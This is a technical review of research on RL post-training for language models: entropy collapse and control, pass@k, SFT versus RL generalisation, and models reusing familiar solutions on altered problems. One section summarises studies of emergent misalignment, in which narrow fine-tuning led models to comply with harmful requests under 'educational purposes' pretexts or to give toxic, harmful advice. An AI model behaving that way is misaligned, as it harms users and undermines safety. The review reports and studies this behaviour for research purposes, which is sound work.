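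There are good reasons to expect some ceiling. At zero entropy, every group of answers is all correct or all wrong, so learning stops. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) restates the exponential relation and cites a proof that entropy limits the size of the training updates. But neither point shows that the ceiling must be where the fitted curve puts it. Entropy and accuracy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve would connect them even if both simply reflected how much the model had learned. Cui and colleagues say that the relation may not be universal, because different patterns appeared in studies that used other models or training answers from another source.

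*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) qualifies the relation further. It compared several RL methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and their ranking by accuracy did not match their ranking by entropy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model still solved 71.0% of the competition problems in MATH500 when it always chose the most likely token. The best method scored 77.2%. Low entropy may reduce accuracy, but near-zero entropy doesn't mean that a run has failed. The curve is most useful for predicting how one run will continue if nobody intervenes, and much less useful for choosing between methods.

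### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

If RL rewards only what a model already produces, it may just make the model's existing solutions more frequent. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared base models with versions trained by RLVR on maths, programming and questions about images. The maths models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

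The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. To see how this can happen, suppose a model solves each of two problems with probability 0.1, which gives a pass@1 of 0.1 and a pass@256 of almost 1. If RL raises the probability to 0.8 for one problem and cuts it to zero for the other, pass@1 rises to 0.4 and pass@256 falls to 0.5. Yue and colleagues found this kind of shift on Minerva, where after RL more problems had success rates near 1, fewer had low rates, and more had a rate of zero.

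They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at several points.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

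In the first 150 steps, accuracy on new problems more than doubled and pass@256 barely changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new ones, while pass@256 on new problems fell by 4.4 points. So most of the decline in the range of problems the model could solve happened while it was overfitting to the training problems. A larger or more varied set of training problems might have delayed this decline.

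The paper's claim that base models overtake RL models everywhere is also a little stronger than its figures support. In a comparison of six RL algorithms on the new problems, three had a pass@256 between 69.2% and 69.7%, just above the base model's 69.1%.

A model given hundreds of attempts can get answers right by luck. Answers in AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL model. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the RL model, after they left out one unclear case. Lucky guesses are less likely in programming, where an answer has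 to pass every test.

The models solved mostly the same problems before and after RL. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 and its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including one that the starting model had not. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because those solutions contained methods that the base model would hardly ever have sampled.

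Lower entropy explains only part of the range a model loses during RL. When Yue and colleagues raised an RL model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, the RL model solved slightly more problems given many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. A higher temperature can't restore the base model's balance between different methods.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu et al., 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that RL on a model's own answers cannot reach a solution to which the base model gives no probability. This is true, but language models give nearly every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. In practice, RL can reach a solution only if it is likely enough to be sampled during training.

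The main reply came from Liu and others (2025), who introduced the ProRL method and used it to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They reported that it beat its starting model even with many attempts, including on some tasks where the starting model never succeeded. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy* (2025) says that Liu and others sustained this long run by loosening the upper clipping limit, which is explained below, and adding a KL penalty. Several times during training, they also cleared the optimiser's record of past updates and replaced the reference model, so that the penalty held the model near a recent version of itself instead of near its starting point. Wu and others also examined the ProRL model and found that it had lost the ability to solve more problems than it had newly learned to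 solve.

These results are easier to reconcile if we consider how learning on one problem affects another. Suppose a model solves a hard problem with probability 0.0001. It would probably fail in all of 1,024 attempts, and training on that problem alone would almost never produce a correct solution to reward. But training on easier problems changes the same weights. If that raises the probability to 0.01, a correct solution appears in 7.7% of groups of eight attempts, and RL can make it common. Although the ability was technically present in the base model, it would be new in practice. It is unclear how often this happens, and whether the gains outnumber the problems that the model stops being able to solve.

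Newer work tries to make such gains more frequent. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that the order of training problems can do this. Its test is whether the trained model can solve problems that the base model never solved with the same number of attempts. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LaDi-RL*, varied whole solutions instead of single tokens. Their system first generates a block of numbers that represents a line of reasoning, then writes an answer based on it. With one attempt, it beat ordinary RL by 9.4 percentage points on programming and 5.7 on maths, and with many attempts it beat the base model. However, it learned from a large set of worked solutions before RL began, and the researchers say that RL turned range gained at that earlier stage into accuracy on one attempt. The comparison with the base model therefore doesn't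 show that RL added the range.

On balance, the evidence supports Yue and colleagues' view that short training runs on a narrow set of problems mostly sharpen what a model can already do. There is less evidence about longer and broader training. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters and answered each problem in a single turn, and they suggest that longer training and tasks with many steps of feedback might take a model beyond its existing abilities.

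### When entropy explodes

One way to counter entropy collapse is to reward entropy itself. Older RL research often did this by adding αH to the objective, where H is the entropy and α sets the size of the bonus. This is harder with language models because they choose among so many tokens.

An entropy bonus can reward a model more for nonsense than for a sensible alternative. Suppose a model is 99% sure of the next token and has a vocabulary of 150,000. If the remaining 1% goes to one sensible alternative, the entropy is 0.06 nats. If it is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, the entropy is 0.18 nats, so the bonus is three times as large. Longer answers are also more likely to contain nonsense. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being nonsense, a solution of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing none. At 1% per token, that chance falls to about 4 in 100,000.

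Too much exploration can reinforce itself. Once nearly all answers are wrong, most groups have no variation in reward, so every advantage in them is zero. The entropy bonus is then the only thing still changing the model, and it keeps raising entropy.

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) show both failures in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*. Under plain GRPO the model's entropy collapsed, and when they added an entropy bonus it exploded and training became unstable. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) argues that most earlier work addressed only collapse. It explains that when entropy is too high, random variation obscures the training signal, making it hard to tell which tokens helped to produce a good answer.

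An adjustable bonus is safer than a fixed one. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one that raises or lowers its weight, α, to keep entropy above a chosen floor. One such floor was 0.37, the model's average entropy on 1,000 training problems before RL began. Adjusting α prevents the bonus from growing without limit, but it still treats every position in the text alike.

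### How to keep entropy in a useful range

Newer remedies mostly leave the reward alone and change which tokens training can move, and by how much.

The simplest method adjusts a limit that GRPO already has. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and a rule called clipping stops it from pushing a token's probability further up or down once that probability has changed by a set proportion, usually 20%. A token with probability 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the upper limit, but a token with probability 0.01 stops at about 0.012. Asymmetric clipping, or "clip-higher", raises only the upper limit. Raising it from 20% to 28% reduces the minimum number of batches a token needs to get from 0.01 to 0.5 from 22 to 16.

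*Clip-Low Increases Entropy* shows that the two limits have opposite effects on entropy. The probabilities of rare tokens change most in proportion to their size, so they tend to reach either limit first. The upper limit therefore mainly blocks increases in these probabilities, which would have raised entropy, while the lower limit mainly blocks decreases, which would have reduced it. The researchers tested this by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on random rewards, from which it could learn nothing about the task. Entropy still moved as predicted, and it did the same in a larger model trained on real rewards.

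Clipping takes little compute, but it limits updates based only on how much a token's probability has changed, regardless of the effect on entropy. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* found that clip-higher prevented entropy collapse but accuracy still stalled later in training.

Cui and colleagues address the cause of entropy collapse directly. They calculate how much each token contributes to the covariance between probability and advantage, then limit the updates from a small number of tokens with high contributions. Clip-Cov leaves a random selection of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest contributions. verl's *Recipe*, a guide to using the methods in an open-source RL library, lists average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model gained about 15% on two recent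 AIME exams. These gains are better evidence than the fitted curve that collapse limits performance, because the researchers changed entropy deliberately and accuracy improved.

Limiting the effect of tokens that reduce entropy does not stop entropy from rising too far. Wang and colleagues therefore ignore tokens that raise or lower entropy unusually strongly. *Taming Extreme Tokens* gradually reduces the weight of extreme tokens instead of cutting them off at a threshold.

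Clip-Cov can also fail badly. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required form fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. With nearly every answer wrong, most updates had no differences in reward to learn from and no tokens for Clip-Cov to hold back, so the model never recovered.

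A third group of methods protects exploration only where it is likely to matter. Most tokens in a solution finish a word or continue a calculation, but a few determine which method the model tries next. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* argues that most of the benefit of RL comes from the minority of tokens where the model is uncertain. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives extra credit to tokens at uncertain points, which encourages longer reasoning there without directly rewarding the model for becoming less certain.

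In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) add a small entropy bonus at positions where several tokens are plausible and the top two have similar probabilities. They calculate the bonus only over the plausible tokens, so the model isn't rewarded for making nonsense more likely. They also add a penalty if average entropy at these positions falls below a set fraction of its level at the start of training.

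They tested the method on a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, using five sets of competition problems. With majority voting over the model's answers, the average score was 41.6%, compared with 35.5% for GRPO, 37.8% for the covariance methods and 38.7% for an adjustable entropy bonus. Removing either part of the method lowered the score by about 3 points. But the average accuracy of single answers was 32.7%, barely above the 32.4% for the adjustable bonus. Three of the five test sets have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem in any of them raises the overall average by 0.67 points. The majority-voting lead over the adjustable bonus is therefore equivalent to four or five problems in those sets.

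Cao and colleagues instead target tokens the model is already nearly certain about. They put a KL penalty on these tokens, making it stronger where the covariance is high, and train on easier problems first. They report better results than other entropy methods on six benchmarks with models of three sizes. Both approaches could work, since the first keeps real choices open and the second slows their loss.

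People often find a workable setting by trial and error. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes five versions of a small search agent. Entropy collapsed in the first and exploded in the second and third. Clip-higher alone was not enough in the fourth. In the fifth, which used Clip-Cov, entropy swung by smaller and smaller amounts.

No method is consistently best. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy on five benchmarks at 3 billion parameters, and KL-Cov had the highest at 7 billion. The ranking also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. With one attempt on MATH500, the 7-billion-parameter model was most accurate, at 77.2%, when trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with asymmetric clipping. With 64 attempts, it solved 92.6% of the problems when trained with DAPO and 94.0% when trained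 with KL-Cov.

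## How well do tuned models handle inputs unlike their training data?

People fine-tune a model on one set of inputs and then use it on others. A support model tuned on messages about kitchenware will eventually get one about medicine. Tuning may have improved its answer to that message, made it worse or hardly changed it, and we can't tell which from good scores on kitchenware messages.

### Low scores and losses from tuning

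Researchers tune a model on one kind of input, then test it on new examples of that kind and on inputs that differ in some known way. A lower score on the unfamiliar inputs doesn't show that tuning did harm, because those inputs may be harder. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes an image classifier tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. The classifier scored 98% on new pictures from that set and 82% on STL, a similar set, but tuning could still have raised both scores.

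We can see the effect of tuning only by comparing the tuned model with the untuned one. Suppose tuning raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 90% on familiar inputs and from 50% to 55% on unfamiliar ones. The gap grows from 10 points to 35, even though tuning improved accuracy on both. Tuning might lower another model's accuracy on the same unfamiliar inputs from 80% to 70%. That model would still score higher on them than the first, even though tuning made it less accurate.

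Comparing several tuning methods with the same data and amount of computing helps to show whether the method or the data caused a drop in performance. The untuned model can be a misleading baseline, though, because it sometimes gives the right answer in a form the test doesn't accept. Tuning that only corrects the format can then look like an improvement in reasoning.

### How fine-tuning can distort good features

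Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of adapting a pretrained image model. The model's earlier layers turn a picture into features, numbers that describe it, and the last layer, or head, turns the features into an answer. Full fine-tuning adjusts every layer, while linear probing trains only a new head and leaves the features unchanged. Across ten tests, full fine-tuning was more accurate on images like the training data (85% on average, against 83% for linear probing) but less accurate on unfamiliar images (59% against 66%).

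To see how this can happen, suppose a model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where x₁ and x₂ describe the input, b₁ and b₂ are the feature weights and v is the head. The correct answer is always 2x₁ + 2x₂.

1. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the model only needs to learn that v is 2.
2. In every tuning example, x₂ is zero. Linear probing still learns v = 2 and gets every possible input right.
3. Full fine-tuning starts with v = 0 and changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. With very small training steps, it ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. Meanwhile b₂ stays at 1, because it has no effect on the error when x₂ is zero.
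4. The tuned model now predicts 2x₁ + 1.25x₂. It gets all the tuning examples right, but when x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, it answers 1.25 instead of 2.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks with two linear layers, assuming good pretrained features and a large shift in the inputs. Stopping early doesn't help, because the model doesn't match linear probing on the unfamiliar inputs at any point in fine-tuning. Training the head first and then all the layers does help. In the example, v would already be 2 when full fine-tuning began, so nothing would need to change. In the image tests, models trained this way scored about 1 point higher than ordinary fine-tuned models on familiar images and 10 points higher on unfamiliar ones. Averaging the weights of the tuned and untuned models also helps.

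Full fine-tuning could still beat linear probing on new images if they closely resembled the tuning images, or if the pretrained features were weaker. The result also applies less directly to language models. The head in these experiments started from scratch, but a language model usually keeps the output layer it learned in pretraining, so tuning is less likely to change the other layers to suit a poor head.

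### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Research on language models has mostly compared SFT with RL. Kirk and others reported in 2023 that RLHF generalised better than SFT to new inputs but reduced the diversity of outputs. *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 survey, likewise describes RLHF models as coping well with new prompts but having low entropy. Better generalisation and lower diversity are compatible, because a model can give nearly the same answer every time it sees one input and still change that answer when the input changes.

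In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks whose rules they could change. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which takes both text and images.

In GeneralPoints, the researchers' card game, the model gets four playing cards and has to write a formula that equals 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt states the new rule. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model follows written directions through city streets. In training it gives its moves as compass directions, such as "northeast", but the test requires relative ones, such as "slightly left". In separate tests with images, the researchers kept the rules the same but changed the images, replacing black suits with red ones and New York with other cities.

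Every run started from a model that had already been through some SFT. The researchers then trained it further with either SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each.

| Task and change | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
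| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

SFT lowered the model's score in all six tests and RL raised it. RL's 15.0% on the card game is poor, but it is 3.5 points above the starting score, while SFT's 1.3% on navigation means the model lost an ability it already had. The navigation scores for new directions measure accuracy on single steps, so they overstate how often the model would reach its destination. If errors were independent, a model with 91.8% accuracy per step would complete 43% of ten-step routes.

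RL's advantage depended partly on how many times the model could revise its answer after feedback from a checker. In a separate experiment on the text version of the card game, RL improved accuracy under the new values by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one.

The amount of SFT before RL also mattered. Without any SFT, the model wrote long, rambling responses that the checker couldn't score, so RL had nothing to reinforce. After too much SFT, the model kept applying the old rule, so RL could not restore performance under the new ones.

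### Prompts that never change

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced SFT's failure to generalize and traced much of it to the training prompts. The instructions in those prompts never changed, so the model could ignore them and still get every example right.

They tested this idea with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Models learned the game with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then received prompts that renamed the commands, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4. After SFT on correct moves, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the familiar puzzles and none of the renamed ones. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but made the game accept only the old commands, the model solved 93%. This is rigidity in the strict sense, because the model could still solve the puzzles but ignored the prompt and gave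 the old commands even when the game required the new ones.

To remedy this, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words in each training example and gave the words' meanings in the prompt, so the model had to read the instructions to get the examples right. They also tried training on worked reasoning instead of bare answers. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, with the last column covering the version of the card game that Chu and colleagues changed.

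| Training | Familiar Sokoban | Renamed commands (three versions) | Larger grid with two boxes | Cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% |
| SFT, answers with varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT, worked reasoning with varied prompts | 100% | 97–100% | 40% | 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55–76% | 10% | 80% |

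Varied prompts solved the problem of renamed commands but barely helped in the card game when jacks, queens and kings counted as 11, 12 and 13. When those cards all counted as 5, varied prompts raised accuracy from 23% to 71%, probably because 5 was a familiar number, while the higher values required arithmetic that the examples had never shown. Fixed prompts therefore explain only part of what Chu and colleagues found. Their SFT model may also have lacked a method for handling new numbers, which examples with worked reasoning can teach.

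SFT with both changes beat RL on every test in the table, but the comparison favoured SFT. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model already tuned with RL on each task. Some of the RL runs were also weak, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the RL model solved only 43% of the familiar Sokoban puzzles. For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the version with the best average score on the tests themselves, so the figures are probably somewhat too high.

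### How long to train, and on what

Some of SFT's apparent failures come from stopping training too soon. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked solutions. After one pass, maths scores rose sharply, but gains elsewhere were small and some scores fell below the base model's, which matched earlier findings against SFT. When the researchers continued for eight passes, several of the other scores dipped and then recovered. By the end, accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% in programming, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions, and from 64.2% to 68.9% in following instructions.

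The model's responses were longest when its scores were lowest, and early responses kept returning to unproductive approaches. Later responses were shorter and more accurate. A researcher who tested the model during the dip in scores would have concluded that maths training doesn't transfer.

But longer training doesn't always help. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with fixed prompts, accuracy on renamed commands typically rose briefly, then fell close to zero as SFT continued. Ren and colleagues also saw performance fall, even in maths, when they trained for 16 passes at a high, constant learning rate.

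Whether tuning helps a model on other subjects depends on the quality of the example solutions. Training on long solutions to Countdown, a simple number game, raised the Qwen model's programming score to 43.8% and its science score to 53.0%. Training on lower-quality solutions to ordinary maths problems reduced these scores to 20.4% and 38.4%. Habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake may therefore matter more than the subject of the examples. Weaker models gained little from the same Countdown solutions and seemed to copy their length without learning to use their methods.

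SFT and RL also usually train on different amounts of data. In RL a model may write eight attempts at each problem, while SFT often uses one correct solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on 12 tests of reasoning in other areas, such as science, planning and everyday physics. The untuned model averaged 33.8 and the RL model 43.8.

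| Source of the SFT solutions | One solution per problem | As many attempts as RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, a stronger model | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-tuned model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

With the larger amount of data, SFT matched RL, but only if most of the solutions came from the RL-tuned model. When all the solutions came from the stronger model, SFT scored 7 points below RL. The best mixture's lead over RL is about the size of its standard error, which covers only the choice of test questions. Hou and colleagues trained each model once, so another run might reverse the order. On a second base model, the best mixture and RL scored nearly the same, at 42.6 and 42.5.

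Answer format accounts for much of the gap in the smaller experiment. One of the 12 tests, MMLU-Pro, has up to ten options per question, so guessing would score around 10%. The model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, and 0.8% on a related test, MMLU-Pro+. It must usually have failed to give an answer the scorer could read. These two tests contribute 6.3 points of the RL model's 8.9-point lead over that model. A model that can't adapt its format is still less useful, but this is a much narrower weakness than an inability to reason outside maths.

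Hou and colleagues suggest that larger datasets help because they contain more of the rare ways to solve a problem. The tuned model used rare methods in 108 correct answers on MMLU-Pro, but in 40 when the researchers removed such methods from the training solutions. They also used about 98,600 attempts with wrong final answers, which improved results further, perhaps because many of the intermediate steps were sound.

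A proof for a very simple network supports this. In it, SFT fails on methods that are too rare in its examples, while RL learns all the correct answers equally well. But the network starts with no preference among those answers. A real model usually has strong preferences, which RL tends to keep or strengthen, so the proof probably makes RL look better at preserving rare methods than it is.

The two studies' results on repetition seem to conflict. With the number of training steps held constant, Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes through 2,500 examples than from one pass through 20,000. Hou and colleagues got worse results when they repeated a smaller set of solutions, but their full set already contained about eight attempts at each problem. Both results would make sense if a model benefits from revisiting a problem, and benefits more when it sees a different solution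 each time.

RL also selects its training data, unlike SFT, because under GRPO a model learns only from problems that it solves on some attempts but not others. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes some of RL's advantage in models that handle images to this kind of selection, and proposes filtering SFT data to get the same benefit.

Chu and colleagues' slogan is too broad. SFT can transfer well if its examples vary the instructions, show the reasoning and cover many methods. But Lin's and Hou's best SFT results both relied on solutions from models already trained with RL. SFT is therefore a good way to pass on what RL has found, but it's still unclear how well it would do without RL at any stage. How much each method changes a model may also matter, since researchers have linked RL's smaller changes to less forgetting of earlier skills.

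### Falling back on a default

When an input is very unfamiliar, a model may stop responding to its details. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) proposes that, as inputs get further from the training data, a network's predictions often approach a constant close to the best prediction it could make without seeing the input. The more common belief is that networks behave erratically on such inputs and make confident mistakes.

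Suppose a classifier sends customer messages to one of three departments, and 50% of its training messages belonged to delivery, 30% to refunds and 20% to technical support. If it had to give every message the same probabilities, these shares would be the best choice, because they minimise the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct department. We would therefore expect it to give probabilities near 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a message in a language it has never seen. It would send the message to delivery, perhaps wrongly, but the entropy of its prediction would be about 1.03 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options. A developer could use this high entropy as a warning. This fits an earlier finding by Hendrycks and Gimpel that classifiers tend to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs.

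The default response depends on how training scores mistakes. Suppose the classifier gains 1 point for a correct choice, loses 4 for a wrong one and scores 0 for passing the message to a person. Sending everything to delivery would average −1.5 points, so the best constant response would be to pass every message to a person. In principle, a developer could therefore train a model to be cautious on unfamiliar inputs.

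The Sokoban models failed in another way, by applying everything they had learned but ignoring one instruction. They still chose different moves for different boards, so they had not fallen back on a constant output. High entropy might reveal such a fallback, but a model that confidently applies an old rule would not show high entropy.

Identifying a default is harder in a language model. Tuning makes stock replies more common on familiar requests too, so a stock reply to a strange question doesn't prove that the strangeness caused it. A better test would measure whether replies to many unrelated questions become more alike as the questions get stranger.

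### When narrow training has broad effects

A model may also apply a new behaviour too widely. In Ren and colleagues' study, training only on maths examples made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. While working through such a request, the models wrote justifications such as "for educational purposes" and then produced the harmful content. The effect was much larger with long worked reasoning than without it. The habit of continuing until a problem is solved may have transferred along with the useful skills.

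In emergent misalignment, tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. Betley and others first reported it in 2025. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general questions that weren't about code. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

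Tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough by itself. Tuning on insecure code that the examples presented as educational did not have it either, so the flaws alone can't explain the change and the code's apparent purpose must matter. One interpretation is that the model learns to act like someone who would knowingly supply bad code, and such a person might also give bad advice on other subjects.

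*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned responses from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then adjusted the tuned model's internal activity while it was answering, using a pattern associated with honesty from the original model. This cut the rate to between 20.8% and 24.2%, so the original behaviour was still partly recoverable.

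It is still uncertain how common the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it robust across model families, sizes and tuning methods, citing work in which a tiny set of added weights was enough to cause it. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 models with publicly available weights and found consistent misalignment across repeated training runs in only two. The misalignment was concentrated in the largest models. Stopping training early removed the effect in one model but only made it less visible in another.

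Superficial features of the training data may explain some of the disagreement. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to such features. They also examined earlier evidence that a little further training makes a model behave well again. Most of this rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for response length.

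Misalignment also varies from question to question within one model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow tuning helped to predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. Where the behaviour spreads therefore depends partly on what the model had already learned. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects.

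An absolute safety score can't settle these questions, because a model may have given some bad answers before tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore measures how tuning changes eight kinds of misbehaviour, and compares each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one. It also reports ability, coherence and refusals separately, because a model that has become worse at answering questions could otherwise look misaligned.

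## When do models apply a familiar solution to a changed problem?

A familiar problem with one changed condition can be more misleading than a wholly unfamiliar one, because it resembles the original closely enough to prompt the same solution. Psychologists call the human version of this mistake the Einstellung effect, in which practice with one method keeps people from finding a better one, or the only one that works.

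In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins used problems about measuring water to show that people tend to apply a familiar solution even when a simpler one would work. To measure 100 units with jars that hold 21, 127 and 3, you can fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. After several problems with this solution, you get jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and need 20. The long method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, and people who have practised it tend to use it, although 23 − 3 is quicker. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the long method gives 42, so you have to notice that 28 − 3 works.

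Researchers can measure how hard the later problems are without the habit by testing people who skipped the practice problems. Language models have no obvious equivalent of this group, because researchers would have to train a second model that had never seen the original problem. Instead, they usually alter a well-known problem and compare the model's answers before and after the change.

Changing a few words in a problem can completely change its answer. In an old puzzle, a newborn pair of rabbits takes a month to mature and then produces another pair every month, and each new pair does the same. The number of pairs follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) and reaches 144 in the twelfth month. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) changed the puzzle to make the rabbits "permanently infertile", so there is always one pair. A model without long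 reasoning got this right. A reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers, rejected the literal meaning as trivial, read the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and used the Fibonacci sequence anyway.

### Remembering answers and remembering methods

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) looked for the Einstellung effect in language models by testing them on puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, where some clues seem to belong to several groups. In 2024, Mirzadeh and others built GSM-Symbolic, which puts new names and numbers into school maths problems but keeps the solution steps the same. A lower score on such a test suggests that a model remembers particular problems. Because the steps don't change, the test can't show whether a model uses a well-learned method where it doesn't apply.

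In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote two new versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. The original method still worked for one version but not the other. Both versions stayed close to the original wording, and each had a new answer.

| Model | Original problem | Original method still works | Original method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
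| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

Memorised answers can't explain o1-mini's results, because its accuracy didn't fall when the answer changed and the method stayed the same. They do explain much of the score of MetaMath-13B, a small maths model. It solved 32.3% of the original problems from the public training set and 5.2% of those from the test set. On the changed versions that kept the method, it scored 7.3% and 7.8% respectively, so its advantage on the training problems disappeared.

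The drop in the last column is harder to interpret. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) points out that the changes that break the method also make the problems more complex, and some models may have failed for that reason alone. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 of o1-mini's errors and judged that 40% came from carrying over something from the original problem, compared with 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With so few errors, the estimates are rough, and the true share for o1-mini could plausibly be from about 22% to 61%. At 40%, o1-mini would have failed about 9 of every 100 altered problems because of this kind of mistake.

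In one problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the model must find the chance that they are sitting in a row. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the model must find the chance that the first and third presenters both sit next to the second. The three must still be in a row, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which is true of only two of the six possible orders, so the answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned correctly that all three must be sitting together, but then gave 1/12. It answered correctly in half of 20 attempts, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind, so the same model can apply the old solution on one attempt and avoid it on another.

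Models rarely just copied the original problem's answer. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on the changed problems matched that answer. The exceptions were o1-mini and two Gemini models, but even they produced new working that still contained an assumption from the original problem.

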